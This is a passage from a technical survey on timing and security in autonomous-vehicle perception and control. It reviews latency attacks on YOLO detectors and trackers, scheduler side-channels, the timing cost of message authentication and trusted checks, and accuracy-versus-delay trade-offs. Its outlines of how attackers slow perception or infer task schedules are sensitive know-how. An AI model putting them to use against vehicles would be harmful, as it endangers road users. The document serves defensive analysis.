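*Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), tests how practical such attacks are and introduces an evaluation framework called EVADE. It concludes that the attacks did not cause the slowdowns claimed for them, that the delays stayed within the timing requirements of later stages, and that three defences worked. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the tests covered four attacks with public code (Phantom Sponges, a later variant of it, *Overload* and an older attack called Daedalus), 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven hardware platforms.

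Much of the disagreement comes from which processor removes the duplicate boxes. EVADE timed this step with growing numbers of artificial boxes, then calculated how many were needed to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When the step ran on a graphics processor, no detector could produce enough boxes.

On an ordinary processor, the delay depended on how many candidates the detector can pass on, which is at most 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. YOLOv5's limit is about three times as high, which allows about ten times as many comparisons. The attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. EVADE calculated these delays from the timing curves and did not time every attack on every platform.

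The original tests also favoured the attackers by letting the detector output up to 30,000 boxes per image, although the default is 300. The attacks were also fragile, since an image that slowed one version or size of YOLO did not slow another, and the Phantom Sponges pattern stopped working on images from a different dataset. Model format explains less of the disagreement, because the attacks still worked after the models were converted between three file formats, and *Overload* also worked on networks compressed to 8-bit numbers.

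The choice of deadline also matters. Groundswell's slowest result on three desktop graphics cards was 46.4 milliseconds, which misses the 30-millisecond deadline that Xia and colleagues use but easily meets EVADE's 100-millisecond deadline. The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, even though the papers reach opposite conclusions.

Neither deadline suits every situation. The car in the earlier braking example had 0.75 seconds to start braking at 20 metres per second, but less than 0.04 seconds at 25. An extra 26 milliseconds would make little difference at the lower speed but would use up most of the available time at the higher one.

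EVADE did not test SlowTrack, SlowPerception or Groundswell. It also left out DetStorm, a projector attack with reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds, because its code was not public. EVADE argues that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but did not measure this. Nor did it test attacks on other sensors, such as CP-FREEZER, which sends altered data by radio to a car that combines its own sensor data with that of other vehicles. CP-FREEZER reports processing times of more than 3 seconds per frame and success in every trial on a real vehicle testbed. EVADE is good evidence that attacks on duplicate removal have little effect on recent YOLO detectors running on graphics processors, but it provides little evidence about attacks on later stages.

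### Slowing the tracker

A tracker compares each new box with each object it is already following, so *M* tracked objects and *D* boxes give up to *MD* pairs. It also keeps an object on its list for a while after the object is no longer detected, in case it has only passed behind a van, so false boxes in one frame create work in later frames.

If the detector outputs at most 500 boxes per frame and the tracker remembers lost objects for 30 frames, an attacker could build up about 15,000 false objects and 7.5 million pairs per frame without exceeding the detector's limit.

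Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, measured this effect with such a limit in place on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. On one street video, SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The whole pipeline took 4.5 times as long. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time and an attack makes it *k* times slower, the total grows by a factor of

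1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

Here *k* was about 43, but tracking normally took only about 8% of the time.

The slowdown factor of 4.5 is far below SlowTrack's original 28, but the experiment was not a direct replication. Gu and colleagues used only one of the attack's three components and placed no limit on how much it could change each image. The slowdown was similar on five other videos, but only 6% on a seventh, the busiest.

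SlowTrack also made the tracker less accurate. Its score on a standard measure of tracking accuracy, where 100 is perfect, fell from 57 to 1. Wrong results may therefore have contributed as much as late ones to the crashes in the original simulations.

Some newer detectors do not need a separate step to remove duplicates. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these detectors on the same type of computer. The detectors' running time changed by no more than 1%, but the false boxes still slowed the trackers that followed. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, detection and tracking with one common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long and met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32 levels, another tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. Removing the vulnerable step therefore moved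 the delay to the tracker, though causing serious harm took much larger changes to the image.

### What the defences give up

The simplest defence is to limit the number of boxes. The limit has to apply before the slow step, because limiting that step's output does not reduce the work it does. One of EVADE's defences lowered the limit on boxes leaving duplicate removal from 300 to 10. Under attack, the count fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. As the survey by Gu and colleagues points out, this does not show that duplicate removal got faster, because it had already processed all the candidates. The lower limit does reduce the load on the tracker, but on a street with more than ten real objects, the system would miss some of them.

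*TrackFlood* measures this loss. The table shows the share of detections on unaltered video that get past each limit and the slowdown that remains under the weaker attack.

| Detector | Boxes allowed per frame | Normal detections kept | Time under attack, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No limit | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26 | No limit | 100% | 1.17 |
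| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

With RT-DETR, the strictest limit loses more than half of the normal detections to prevent an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. Such a limit might be justified against the stronger attack, but Gu and colleagues did not test that combination. They also warn that an attacker who knows the limit could make false boxes score higher than real ones, so that the system would keep the false boxes and discard the pedestrian's box.

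*TrackShield* puts the limits inside the tracker. On the video described above, they allow at most 564 pairs per frame, however many false boxes the attacker adds. This bound follows from the design, but it covers only the comparisons and is not a worst-case execution time for the whole tracker. With the limits alone, 80% of frames still missed a 50-millisecond deadline. Gu and colleagues therefore added a monitor that checks for unusual growth in the number of tracked objects and deletes suspicious ones. Together, the limits and the monitor cut late frames from 100% to 0.7%. On normal video, they added about a millisecond per frame and lowered the tracking score by about one point.

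The defense reduces tracking more during an attack, when the tracker followed an average of 1.8 objects, compared with 20.5 normally. While the monitor signals an attack, it deletes every new object from the tracker, including any pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. The tracker then meets its deadlines but leaves out most objects. This could be more dangerous than running late, because a missed deadline is easy to detect and can trigger emergency braking, which an on-time report of an empty road will not do. Designers could use the monitor's alarm to trigger the braking instead.

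Training can reduce the number of false boxes a detector produces. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on attacked images, with a target number of boxes based on what the hardware can process in time. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second, or from about 77 to 23 milliseconds per image. The undefended time would also miss a 33-millisecond deadline but meet EVADE's 100-millisecond limit.

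The training reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, though Wang and colleagues report a smaller loss than with earlier defences, and better accuracy under attack. It also sets no upper limit on the number of boxes, so a new attack could still exceed the target.

A detector could instead do the same amount of work for every image. This would also stop attackers from using the time taken to remove duplicates to estimate the number of candidates, which can help them improve other attacks on a network they can't inspect. But every image would then take as long as the worst one. For YOLOv5 on the desktop card that Xia and colleagues used, that means at least 41 milliseconds per image instead of 15, unless engineers also lower the limit on candidates.

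### When a regular schedule helps the attacker

Regular timing leaks information too. Response-time analysis depends on tasks that start at known intervals and have fixed priorities. In the earlier example, a motor controller (M) runs for 1 millisecond every 4, a brake monitor (B) for 2 every 6 and a neural network (N) for 3 every 12. If all three start together, this pattern repeats every 12 milliseconds:

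| Millisecond | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | M | B | B | N | M | N | B | B | M | N | idle | idle |

Suppose an attacker has taken over the network's program and knows that the motor controller runs every 4 milliseconds. The program records that it ran in milliseconds 3, 5 and 9. The motor controller has a higher priority, so it can't be due at any of those times. That rules out the sequences 3, 7, 11 and 1, 5, 9, and leaves 0, 4, 8 and 2, 6, 10. If the program is also running in millisecond 10, only 0, 4, 8 is possible, and the attacker can predict every future run of the motor controller.

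Chen, Mohan and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers*, showed that fixed-priority schedules leak future start times. They implemented their method on real-time Linux and FreeRTOS and used the predicted times in two attacks on real hardware. The attacker's program needs no special privileges, because it only analyses its own running times. *On Scheduler Side-Channels in Dynamic-Priority Real-Time Systems* (2020) studies the same leak in systems whose priorities change at run time.

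Knowing the schedule mainly makes other attacks more effective. *REORDER* (2018) gives two examples. An attacker could time a denial-of-service attack to hit one critical task, or choose the best moment to examine a shared cache for traces of another program's data.

Schedule randomisation varies the order of tasks at random, which makes their start times harder to predict. The scheduler only uses orders that let every task meet its deadline. *REORDER* applies this method to systems with changing priorities, and *TaskShuffler++* (2019) applies it to systems with fixed priorities.

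The deadline limits how much randomisation can hide. Suppose a task runs for *C* milliseconds without interruption and must finish within *D*. If it can start only on whole milliseconds, it has at most *D* − *C* + 1 possible start times. The motor controller has four, so an attacker who could previously predict every run would still guess right at least a quarter of the time. The controller's response time, which was always 1 millisecond, would vary between 1 and 4 and average 2.5 if all four start times were equally likely. Each additional start time hides the task a little better but adds another millisecond of jitter. The scheduler will often hide less than this, because it must also protect the other tasks' deadlines.

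This is a true trade-off for any task whose results take effect as soon as it finishes. The system still meets every deadline, but a controller that relied on a constant delay may perform worse. Logical execution time, which holds each command until the next cycle, would remove the jitter but let the attacker predict when commands take effect.

*TaskShuffler++* also notes that a task becomes easier to predict as its deadline approaches. If the motor controller has not run in the first three milliseconds of its period, it must run in the fourth. Randomisation gives no protection against an attacker who can observe the schedule directly.

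Randomising the schedule may even make some attacks easier. *On Scheduler Side-Channels in Dynamic-Priority Real-Time Systems* cites a study which argues that randomisation can expose fixed-priority systems to more risks. For example, engineers can arrange a fixed schedule so that an untrusted program never runs just before a critical task, when it could tamper with the task's inputs. A random schedule will sometimes run the program at that point unless the scheduler has a rule against it.

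## What security measures cost in time

Many security measures use processor or network time in every cycle, even when nobody is attacking. A check that takes a tenth of a millisecond may make no difference to one system but cause another to miss its deadlines, depending on where the extra work falls.

### Authenticating one sensor message

Suppose a sensor sends its readings to a brake controller over a network that an attacker can write to. To protect a reading, the sensor's processor combines it with a secret key to compute a short number called a message authentication code, or tag. The calculation usually includes a counter, so that the controller can reject a message that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The controller, which has the same key, recomputes the tag and uses the reading only if the two tags match.

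In *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lesi, Jovanov and Pajic (2018) measured the first of these steps on a small 96-megahertz processor. Computing a tag for one reading took about 100 microseconds, 20 times as long as a complete update of a simple controller. The system must also send the tag. A message on a standard CAN bus, which links control units in many cars, holds at most 64 bits of data, so if a reading already fills its message, a 64-bit tag needs a second one.

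| Step | Added time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the tag | About 0.1 ms | Measured on hardware |
| Send it in a second message | Up to about 0.135 ms at 1 megabit per second, plus any wait for the bus | Calculated from the message format |
| Recompute and compare it | About 0.1 ms | Assumes a similar processor at the other end |

The total is about a third of a millisecond, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels less than 7 millimetres. This delay hardly matters for a single message, but it becomes a problem when a processor handles many messages or when dozens of control units share one bus.

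Engineers can avoid sending the second message by shortening the tag to fit into the first, but a shorter tag is easier to guess. An attacker who sends random tags needs 2ᵇ attempts on average to guess a tag of *b* bits. At 50 messages a second, that takes about 22 minutes for a 16-bit tag and nearly four days for a 24-bit tag. The controller could stop accepting messages from the sensor after a few wrong tags, but an attacker could then block the sensor's messages by sending wrong tags.

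### How a short check delays other tasks

The earlier example of response-time analysis had a motor controller that runs for 1 millisecond every 4, a brake monitor for 2 every 6 and a neural network for 3 every 12. The network has the lowest priority and finishes within 10 milliseconds. Suppose the motor controller now spends 0.5 milliseconds verifying each reading before using it. The network's worst-case response time becomes

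3 + 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 11.5 milliseconds.

The network still meets its 12-millisecond deadline, but a 0.5-millisecond check delays it by 1.5 milliseconds, because the motor controller interrupts it three times and the check runs each time. The longest check that would still let the network meet its deadline is about 0.67 milliseconds. A 1-millisecond check would require 108% of the processor's time, so the network would fall further behind with every cycle.

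| Check added | Network's worst-case response time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 ms |
| 0.5 ms in every run of the motor controller | 11.5 ms |
| 1 ms in every run of the motor controller | No limit, because the processor is overloaded |
| 1 ms in every second run of the motor controller | 12 ms |
| 1 ms in every run of the network | 11 ms |

Even with the new 1-millisecond check, the motor controller finishes 2 milliseconds before its next run is due. An engineer who tested only this task would therefore miss the problem.

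Omitting the check does not make the 10-millisecond figure safe, because response-time analysis assumes that every program behaves as expected. Völp, Kozhaya and Esteves-Verissimo, in *Facing the Safety-Security Gap in RTES*, explain how a program controlled by an attacker can break this assumption without exceeding its allotted time. It can access memory in an unusual pattern that keeps pushing other programs' data out of a shared cache, slowing those programs down. The operating system can only partly prevent this, because it assigns memory in blocks too large to separate the programs completely. Völp and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured the effect under attack. Mubeen, Lisova and Vulgarakis Feljan (2020), in *Timing Predictability and Security in Safety-Critical Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, go further and argue that predictable timing requires security.

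### Authenticating only some messages

The table shows that a check may fit in every second run even when there isn't enough time for it in every run. Lesi and colleagues apply this idea to sensor readings. Their system authenticates some readings and relies on a detector that uses a model of the plant for the others.

The distance sensor described earlier shows why the combination works. It takes ten readings a second, and an attacker who keeps each one within 0.5 metres of the detector's prediction can make the car's estimate nearly 20 metres too long in four seconds. If every fifth reading carries a tag, the attacker has to let that reading through unchanged. If the estimate is 2 metres out when the genuine reading arrives, the jump triggers the alarm. To stay hidden, the attacker must first bring the error back to 0.5 metres or less. The four forged readings between tagged readings can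 therefore be wrong by at most 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 metres.

The error never exceeds 1 metre, however long the attack lasts. If only every tenth reading carries a tag, the limit is 2.5 metres. The engineer can decide how large an error the car can tolerate and authenticate readings just often enough to stay within it. Lesi and colleagues do this with more realistic models by calculating all the errors that a hidden attacker could cause.

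Some plants need several authenticated readings in a row, roughly because a controller cannot calculate speed from a single genuine distance reading. The sensor can compute one authentication tag for the whole block and send it with the last reading. This saves network time, but the controller has to act on the earlier readings before it can verify them.

In one example, three sensing tasks in a car would need 115% of a processor's time to sign every reading. If two of the tasks sign only every second reading, the load falls to 95%. If all three tasks instead took readings half as often and signed every one, the load would fall to about 58%, but the car would be harder to control on every journey, even without an attack.

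Lesi and colleagues also simulated a car with eight control units on one CAN bus. Three controllers took readings every 20 milliseconds.

| Controller | Largest error allowed from an attack | Readings authenticated | Time between tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.4 m in distance, 0.1 m/s in speed | 3 in every 5 | 100 ms |
| Lane keeping | 0.4 m in sideways position | 2 in every 10 | 200 ms |
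| Driveline management | 0.02 radians of twist in the drive shaft | 1 in every 10 | 200 ms |

They report that the system could not meet all its deadlines if it signed every sensor reading. The case study has eight sensor messages, and eight extra messages every 20 milliseconds would use only about 5% of the bus's capacity, so the failure probably came from the tight deadlines of individual messages rather than a lack of capacity. With the policies in the table, the system met its deadlines and used 68% of the bus's capacity. Finding a suitable schedule took about an hour of computing at design time.

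In the simulated attacks without authentication, the attacker took complete control of the car's speed and steering. With the policies in the table, the errors stayed within the limits. Lesi and colleagues then let the control units send extra tags whenever the bus had room. This cut the average time between tags to 46–57 milliseconds and reduced the errors further. Bus use rose to 84%, including some other traffic added for the test, while processor use rose by only 1.5%.

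The attacker in this study knows the plant, the detector and when readings will carry tags, and can forge any reading without a tag. But the attacker does not have the keys and wants to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can send one very large error, and the result then depends on how the car responds to the alarm. Lesi and colleagues also exclude attacks that block messages, which could stop the authenticated readings from arriving.

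The limits on error also depend on a linear model of the plant with well-understood noise. A neural network's failure to detect a pedestrian in a camera image does not fit such a model, so the results do not carry over directly to learned perception.

### Checking commands in a trusted environment

A tag protects a command on its way across a network, but not from an attacker who controls the program that issues it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. A check that runs there still works after an attacker has taken over the rest of the software. (A hypervisor, which a later section covers, separates whole operating systems in a similar way.)

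In *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, Hasan and Mohan (2023) use such an environment, Arm's TrustZone, to check commands before they reach a motor. For a line-following rover, the check confirms that each wheel speed is within a permitted range and that the steering direction suits the rover's position.

Most of the delay comes from entering and leaving TrustZone's protected environment. On a Raspberry Pi running Linux, each switch took about 66 milliseconds. The rover issues four commands every 200 milliseconds, and checking all four took 261 milliseconds, almost exactly as long as four switches. The delay depends heavily on the surrounding software. On a simulated processor with much simpler software, a switch took only 2 milliseconds. Hasan and Mohan attribute the difference to the extra work that Linux and the protected operating system do for each call.

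The rover checks two commands in each cycle because it doesn't have time to check all four. If it always checked the same two, an attacker would change the others. Hasan and Mohan therefore have it choose at random, using game theory to set the probability of each combination. They assume that the attacker knows these probabilities but not which commands the rover will check next. Designers can give more weight to commands that could do more damage.

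They tested the method with four controllers on the Raspberry Pi. Checking every command made all four miss their deadlines, while checking about half let all four meet them. The disadvantage is that a false command may get through several times before a check catches it.

| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Length of cycle | Average added delay in detection | Added delay in the slowest 1% of cases |
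|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 200 ms | 1 cycle | At least 3 cycles (0.6 s) |
| Flight controller | 2 of 5 | 200 ms | 2 cycles | At least 8 cycles (1.6 s) |
| Robotic arm | 2 of 4 | 250 ms | 3 cycles | At least 12 cycles (3 s) |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 300 ms | 2 cycles | At least 8 cycles (2.4 s) |

Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia makes these delays acceptable, since a drone does not hit the ground the moment its propellers stop. This is plausible for the average delay, because a drone that loses all lift falls less than a metre in 0.4 seconds. In 1.6 seconds, however, it falls more than 12 metres, and a drone that loses a single propeller would probably tip over before then.

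The paper also reports that selective checking uses 30% to 47% less processor time than checking every command. It still used 1.5 to 3.2 times as much processor time as no checking. The experiments assume a perfect check, and the check could recognise all the attacks used.

### Acting only after an alarm

A system can avoid most of the continuous time overhead by waiting for signs of an attack before it responds. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) proposes using a detector to monitor how each task runs and flag abnormal behaviour, such as a task taking unusually long. The scheduler then works out how much extra delay the system can tolerate and chooses a response that fits.

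Their measure of tolerable delay is a control cost, which rises as the plant's behaviour gets worse. For a task that runs every *T* milliseconds and finishes after a delay of Δ, the cost must satisfy

α*T* + βΔ ≤ *J*,

where *J* is the highest acceptable cost. The weights α and β come from the physics of the plant and reflect how much it suffers from infrequent updates and from late ones. Rearranging gives a limit on the delay, Δ ≤ (*J* − α*T*)/β. If α is 1, β is 2 and *J* is 36, the network that runs every 12 milliseconds can take up to 12 milliseconds to finish. It normally finishes within 10, at a cost of 32.

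REPOSE can respond to a suspect task in three ways: cleanup, restart, or both. Cleanup clears the cache or other resources that the task used, so that an attacker cannot read leftover data or leave false data there. It takes a fraction ψ of the task's worst-case execution time *C*. Restart discards the task's result and runs the task again, which takes another *C*. Doing both takes (1 + ψ)*C*. Cleanup runs at the highest priority and delays every task, while a restarted task keeps its normal priority and delays only itself and lower-priority tasks.

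Suppose the detector flags the network just as it is about to finish, and ψ is 0.2.

| Response | Extra work | Network finishes after | Possible if no deadline may be missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | Yes |
| Restart | 3 ms | 16 ms | No |
| Cleanup and restart | 3.6 ms | 17.6 ms | No |

Under a weakly hard constraint, the other two responses may also be possible. Banerjee and Hasan define *m* both as the number of deadlines a task must meet and as the number it may miss, but their calculations use the second meaning, at most *m* misses in *k* runs. If the network may miss two deadlines in 20 runs and has missed at most one recently, it can miss another. In this example, cleanup and restart together cause only one miss, because the next run still finishes 0.4 milliseconds before its deadline.

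The scheduler goes through the suspect tasks in order of priority. It tries cleanup and restart together, then restart alone, then cleanup alone, and uses the first response that every task in the system can tolerate. A task can tolerate a response if the added time stays within its limit or if it is still allowed to miss a deadline. If no response fits, the scheduler alerts an operator and leaves the tasks running, although their results may no longer be reliable.

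Banerjee and Hasan report a "feasibility overhead" of 0.06% for weakly hard systems at 80% processor utilisation, compared with 29% for systems that may not miss any deadlines. The paper gives no formula for this overhead, but its description suggests that it measures how often a security response would not fit, rather than a share of processor time. The paper does not state which settings produced the two figures. Elsewhere it gives an overhead below 2% at the same utilisation for systems that allow more than four missed deadlines.

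The evaluation used 5,000 randomly generated sets of ten tasks, all of which met their deadlines before the security work was added. In one comparison, a cleanup took 20% of a task's execution time, tasks could miss two deadlines in 20, and they had missed 5% of their recent deadlines. Since 5% of 20 deadlines is one miss, the rule always allows another, however long the response takes. Much of the advantage over a hard constraint therefore comes from the number of misses the experiment allows. The evaluation does not show that missing two deadlines in 20 is safe for any particular machine, so designers have to establish a safe limit and window separately.

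In a simulation of two masses joined by springs, an attacker corrupted the control input, and the response began a second later. Cleanup alone was the quickest response to carry out, but it left the system in an unsafe state for a long time because the controller had already computed a wrong state from the false input. Restart brought the system back to nearly normal behaviour, and doing both restored it completely.

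REPOSE also assumes that the detector always works correctly, that the system has one processor core, and that each task is stateless, meaning it computes its result from current inputs alone. Many learning-enabled systems would not meet these assumptions. An object tracker, for example, is not stateless, and restarting it could erase its record of a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. REPOSE cannot stop an attacker who tampers with a task's inputs before the task runs, because cleanup happens afterwards. Banerjee and Hasan have not yet tested it on a real control system.

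### Running a network many times

Randomised smoothing, the certified defence described earlier, multiplies the computation needed for each image, because it runs the network on many noisy copies and takes a vote. Engineers can calculate certificates for test images in advance, but a car must still run the network on many copies of every new image, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run.

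Using few copies weakens the protection. In the earlier example, with a noise level σ of 0.5, the network labels 90% of noisy copies "pedestrian" and the certified radius is 0.64. With 11 copies, the vote would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But an attacker who changes the image by 0.5, which is within the certified radius, could reduce the share of "pedestrian" labels to 61%. The 11-copy vote would then be wrong about 22% of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes about 100 copies.

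To also calculate a certificate for each new image, the car needs enough copies to estimate the share of labels reliably. The next table shows the largest radius the car could claim with 95% confidence if every copy received the same label. The table uses two run times from earlier in the report: the 0.83-millisecond median that Sinha and colleagues measured for one image-recognition network, and the 30 milliseconds assumed for the network in the braking example.

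| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius | Total time at 0.83 ms per copy | Total time at 30 ms per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 0.8 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 8 seconds | 5 minutes |

These calculated times assume that the copies run one after another. At 30 milliseconds per copy, even 100 copies would take 3 seconds, four times the 0.75 seconds that the car in the braking example has before it must brake. A graphics processor can handle several copies at once, so the actual delay could be much shorter, but the extra work still uses power and takes capacity from other networks. Each tenfold increase in copies also enlarges the radius by less than the one before.

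Verification tools do not need noisy copies, but they are no easier to use while a vehicle is driving. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, some checks on small image classifiers had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

### When the conflict disappears

Security checks don't cause missed deadlines if the processor has enough spare time. Hasan and Mohan simulated thousands of task sets on four processor cores, with each check taking 10% of a task's execution time. When tasks issued three to five commands per run, the system could check every command and still meet its deadlines as long as the tasks without checks used no more than 60% of the processor. With eight to ten commands, the limit was 40%. These limits are roughly as expected, since ten checks double a task's execution time and so raise a 40% load to 80%.

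A dedicated cryptographic circuit can compute tags without using the main processor's time, though the tags still have to cross the network. CAN FD, a newer version of the CAN bus, carries up to 64 bytes in a message, enough for a reading and a full-length tag. A control unit with both would avoid most of the delay in the first table, but manufacturers cannot easily add this hardware to cars already on the road.

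A better design can sometimes resolve the conflict between security and timing. Hasan and Mohan suggest collecting several commands and switching to the protected environment once for the whole group. If the rover's four commands could wait for one another, it could check all of them in little more than the 66 milliseconds that one switch takes. That is less time than it now takes to check two separately, and no false command would escape the check. The rover's conflict between security and timing would then be due largely to the way it makes its checks.

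Tolerance for missed deadlines is less dependable, because varying run times and latency attacks, both described earlier, can use it up as well as security work. If the system may miss two deadlines in 20 and an attacker causes both misses, the restart needed to recover from the attack would exceed the limit.

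## What accuracy and caution cost in reaction time

A larger network, a vote among several networks or a short wait to confirm that an obstacle is real can each keep a car from making a mistake. But they all take time, and the car keeps moving while they run. A more accurate answer can therefore make the car less safe if the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives.

### Scoring an answer when it arrives

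The usual test of an object detector compares its output with the image it received, however long the computation took. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 60 pixels wide and moves sideways at 100 pixels a second. If a detector draws the box perfectly but takes 0.7 seconds, the pedestrian has moved 70 pixels by then and is completely outside the box. A detector that is 10 pixels off but takes 0.03 seconds would score lower on the usual test, but its box would still cover most of the pedestrian when the detector produced it.

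Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a test that takes the delay into account, now called streaming evaluation. At each time *t*, it takes the detector's most recent finished output and compares it with the true scene at *t*. If output *j* finished at time *s*ⱼ, the test uses the output

φ(*t*) = the latest *j* with *s*ⱼ < *t*.

Each output stays in use until the next one is ready. If a detector takes 0.7 seconds and runs continuously, its latest output is therefore always based on a scene about 0.7 to 1.4 seconds old.

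Li and colleagues tested detectors on street videos at 30 frames a second, using one desktop graphics card. They scored the detectors by average precision, which measures, on a scale up to 100, how well a detector finds objects, places boxes accurately and avoids false detections.

| Arrangement | Time per image | Streaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, accurate detector | 700 ms | 6.2 (38.0 if the delay is ignored) |
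| Fast detector on small images | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector with better-timed starts | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with motion forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Larger images, with motion forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fast detector finished each image before the next one arrived, as engineers often require, but it scored no better overall than the slow one because it missed most small objects. On large objects, it scored 18.1 and the slow one scored 9.3. Large objects in an image are often the nearest, so the fast detector may be the better choice for a car that has to brake for them, even though its overall score is no higher.

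Starting at a better time can mean leaving the processor idle. Suppose a detector takes 60 milliseconds to process an image and a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. When the detector finishes the first image, the newest one is already 27 milliseconds old. If it starts on that image at once, the result will be 87 milliseconds old when it arrives. If it waits 7 milliseconds for the next image, the result will arrive 7 milliseconds later but will be only 60 milliseconds old.

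Forecasting moves each box to where the object should be when the result is ready. This made a slower detector worthwhile, as the last row of the table shows. But even in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the best streaming score was 20.3, about half of what the slow detector scored when its delay was ignored.

*Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) builds the forecast into the network, using a detector trained to output the boxes expected 33 milliseconds after its latest input. The detector works with event cameras, which report changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures. On driving data, perfect boxes that were 33 milliseconds old scored 73 out of 100. Forecasting recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to delay on driving data and 91% on videos of drones, and added 0.84 milliseconds to the average run time. On fast-flying birds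 and insects, the detector scored 21, compared with 2 for the best ordinary detector.

These forecasts assume a fixed delay. The detector that Sen and colleagues started from took 30 milliseconds on average, but one run in ten took more than 37. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) had earlier trained a detector to predict the next video frame, and *DaDe* (2022) points out that this can fail when processing takes longer than one frame. Variation in delay therefore reduces accuracy as well as timeliness. Forecasting also cannot anticipate a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van after the camera has taken its picture.

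### When delay outweighs accuracy

Streaming evaluation measures only perception, so researchers test how delay affects driving by adding it to the control loop of a simulated car. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) does this with a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The car completed at least 92% of its routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83% of runs.

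Other driving systems tolerate more delay. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a simulated driving score of 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), going from one image a second to 20 raised the driving score by only 20%. A delay limit measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to another. In the first two experiments, a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, so the results do not separate the effects of old information and infrequent commands.

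A slow, accurate network can be a better choice than a fast, less accurate one. Xu and colleagues simulated a small racing car that had to stop, with two networks estimating its state. A small network on the car had an error rate of 43% and took 20 milliseconds. A large one in a data centre had an error rate of 21% and took 100 milliseconds, plus 100 for the radio link. The car's average deviation from the ideal path, on a relative scale, was 114 with the small network and 41 with the large one. It fell to 27 when the car acted first on the small network's estimate and then took account of the large one's. The simulation represented the networks' errors as random noise instead of running the networks on images. When Xu and colleagues varied the delays and errors, the large network alone was usually best if its delay was short, and the combination was usually best if that delay was long.

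More accurate perception may not improve the decision even when there is no delay. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) ran the same detector on low- and high-resolution versions of recorded images and passed the results to a fixed driving system. When higher resolution changed the quality of the decision, the decision got worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the data and the driving system. In one image, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard.

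Across 850 recorded scenes, using high resolution for every image did not reliably reduce braking errors. An ideal selector that used high resolution for at most one image in five reduced braking loss by 31%. This loss score penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. The ideal selector cannot be built, because it would require knowing in advance how each decision will turn out. Most of the learned selectors that Cong and Luong tested lost their advantage once their own computation was counted. The test also ignores the extra delay of high resolution, so it probably understates the harm of using it.

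### Ways to get an answer sooner

A smaller network saves time on every input. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shrank networks that detect cars in laser scans. On one dataset, this cut one detector's average time from 48 to 38 milliseconds and more than halved its memory use. The paper also reports the 95th-percentile time, which does not bound the worst case because one run in 20 is slower.

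Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which simplifies the arithmetic and reduces the amount of data to move. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that optimising a network with NVIDIA's TensorRT software cut its running time significantly without a major loss of accuracy, in line with earlier results on quantisation. This too is a measured improvement, not a guaranteed upper bound on running time. A smaller or quantised network should also have a lower worst-case execution time on predictable hardware, but someone would still have to prove a bound on that time.

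An early-exit network has extra outputs partway through, and can stop at one of them if it is confident enough. Suppose a network takes 30 milliseconds to run in full but can stop after 10 milliseconds for 70% of images. Its average time falls to 16 milliseconds, but a difficult image still takes 30, plus the time spent checking whether to stop. In *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe early exits among other ways to save time, but note that predictable worst-case timing can matter more than average efficiency in a safety-critical system.

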